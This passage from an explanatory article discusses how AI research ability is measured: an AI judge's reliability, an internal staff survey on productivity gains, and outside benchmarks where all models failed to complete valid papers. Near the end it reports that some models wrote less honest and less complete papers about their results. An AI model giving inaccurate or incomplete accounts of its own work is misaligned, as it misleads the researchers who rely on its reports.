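The larger uncertainty is whether the judge was right. Nobody had tried the model's proposal, so the judge could have favoured a plausible suggestion that would also have failed. A newer Claude might also win partly because the judge prefers its writing style. Anthropic could test both possibilities by having researchers carry out a sample of the proposals and compare the results.

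Even a perfect version of this test would cover only part of research judgement. It would measure how well Claude chooses the next step in an investigation, which requires some sense of which approaches are dead ends, one of the skills that the agents in both outside tests lacked. But the researcher had already chosen the problem, so the test provides little evidence about whether Claude would choose a good research question.

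Anthropic also asked 130 research staff in March how much Mythos Preview helped them. The median respondent estimated they produced about four times as much as they would without AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. Research as a whole may have sped up even less, because the steps that AI doesn't speed up limit the overall gain (Amdahl's law).

### Low levels outside, fast growth inside

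The outside tests and the companies' records conflict less than they first appear to, because they measure different amounts of work. OpenAI's best-known figure covers tasks of two to four hours, while the outside tests required a whole paper. Suppose a paper needs ten such tasks and all must succeed. An agent that succeeds at 46% of tasks would finish about one paper in 2,400. Doubling its success rate from 23% to 46% would be a large improvement in daily use, but the share of finished papers would stay close to zero. To finish half the papers, the agent would need to succeed at about 93% of the tasks.

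A failed step does less harm in a real project, because the agent can notice it and try again. But to do so the agent must check its work carefully and be willing to change course, and in both outside tests, agents were weak at these. Inside the companies, researchers often choose the task, correct the agent when it goes wrong and decide whether to use the result. An agent can therefore have a high success rate in such work and a low one when it works alone.

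The outside tests also show rapid improvement if partial success counts. In *Into the Unknown*, Claude Opus 4.8 met 60% of the criteria for completeness and sufficiency, Claude Opus 5 met 67% and Claude Opus 5.5 met 80%. GPT-5.6 Sol met 75% and GPT-6 Astra met 84%. The main result does not show these differences, because all five models scored zero for valid submissions. Pass-or-fail marking similarly did not show earlier models' progress at reproducing an experiment.

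GPT-6 Astra met far more of the criteria overall than Claude Opus 4.8, but each model missed at least one of the scientist's targets for the research results on nine of the 15 problems. GPT-6 Astra may still have come closer to the targets it missed, since this count treats a problem with one missed target the same as a problem with several. But much of its advantage came from writing more honest and more complete papers.
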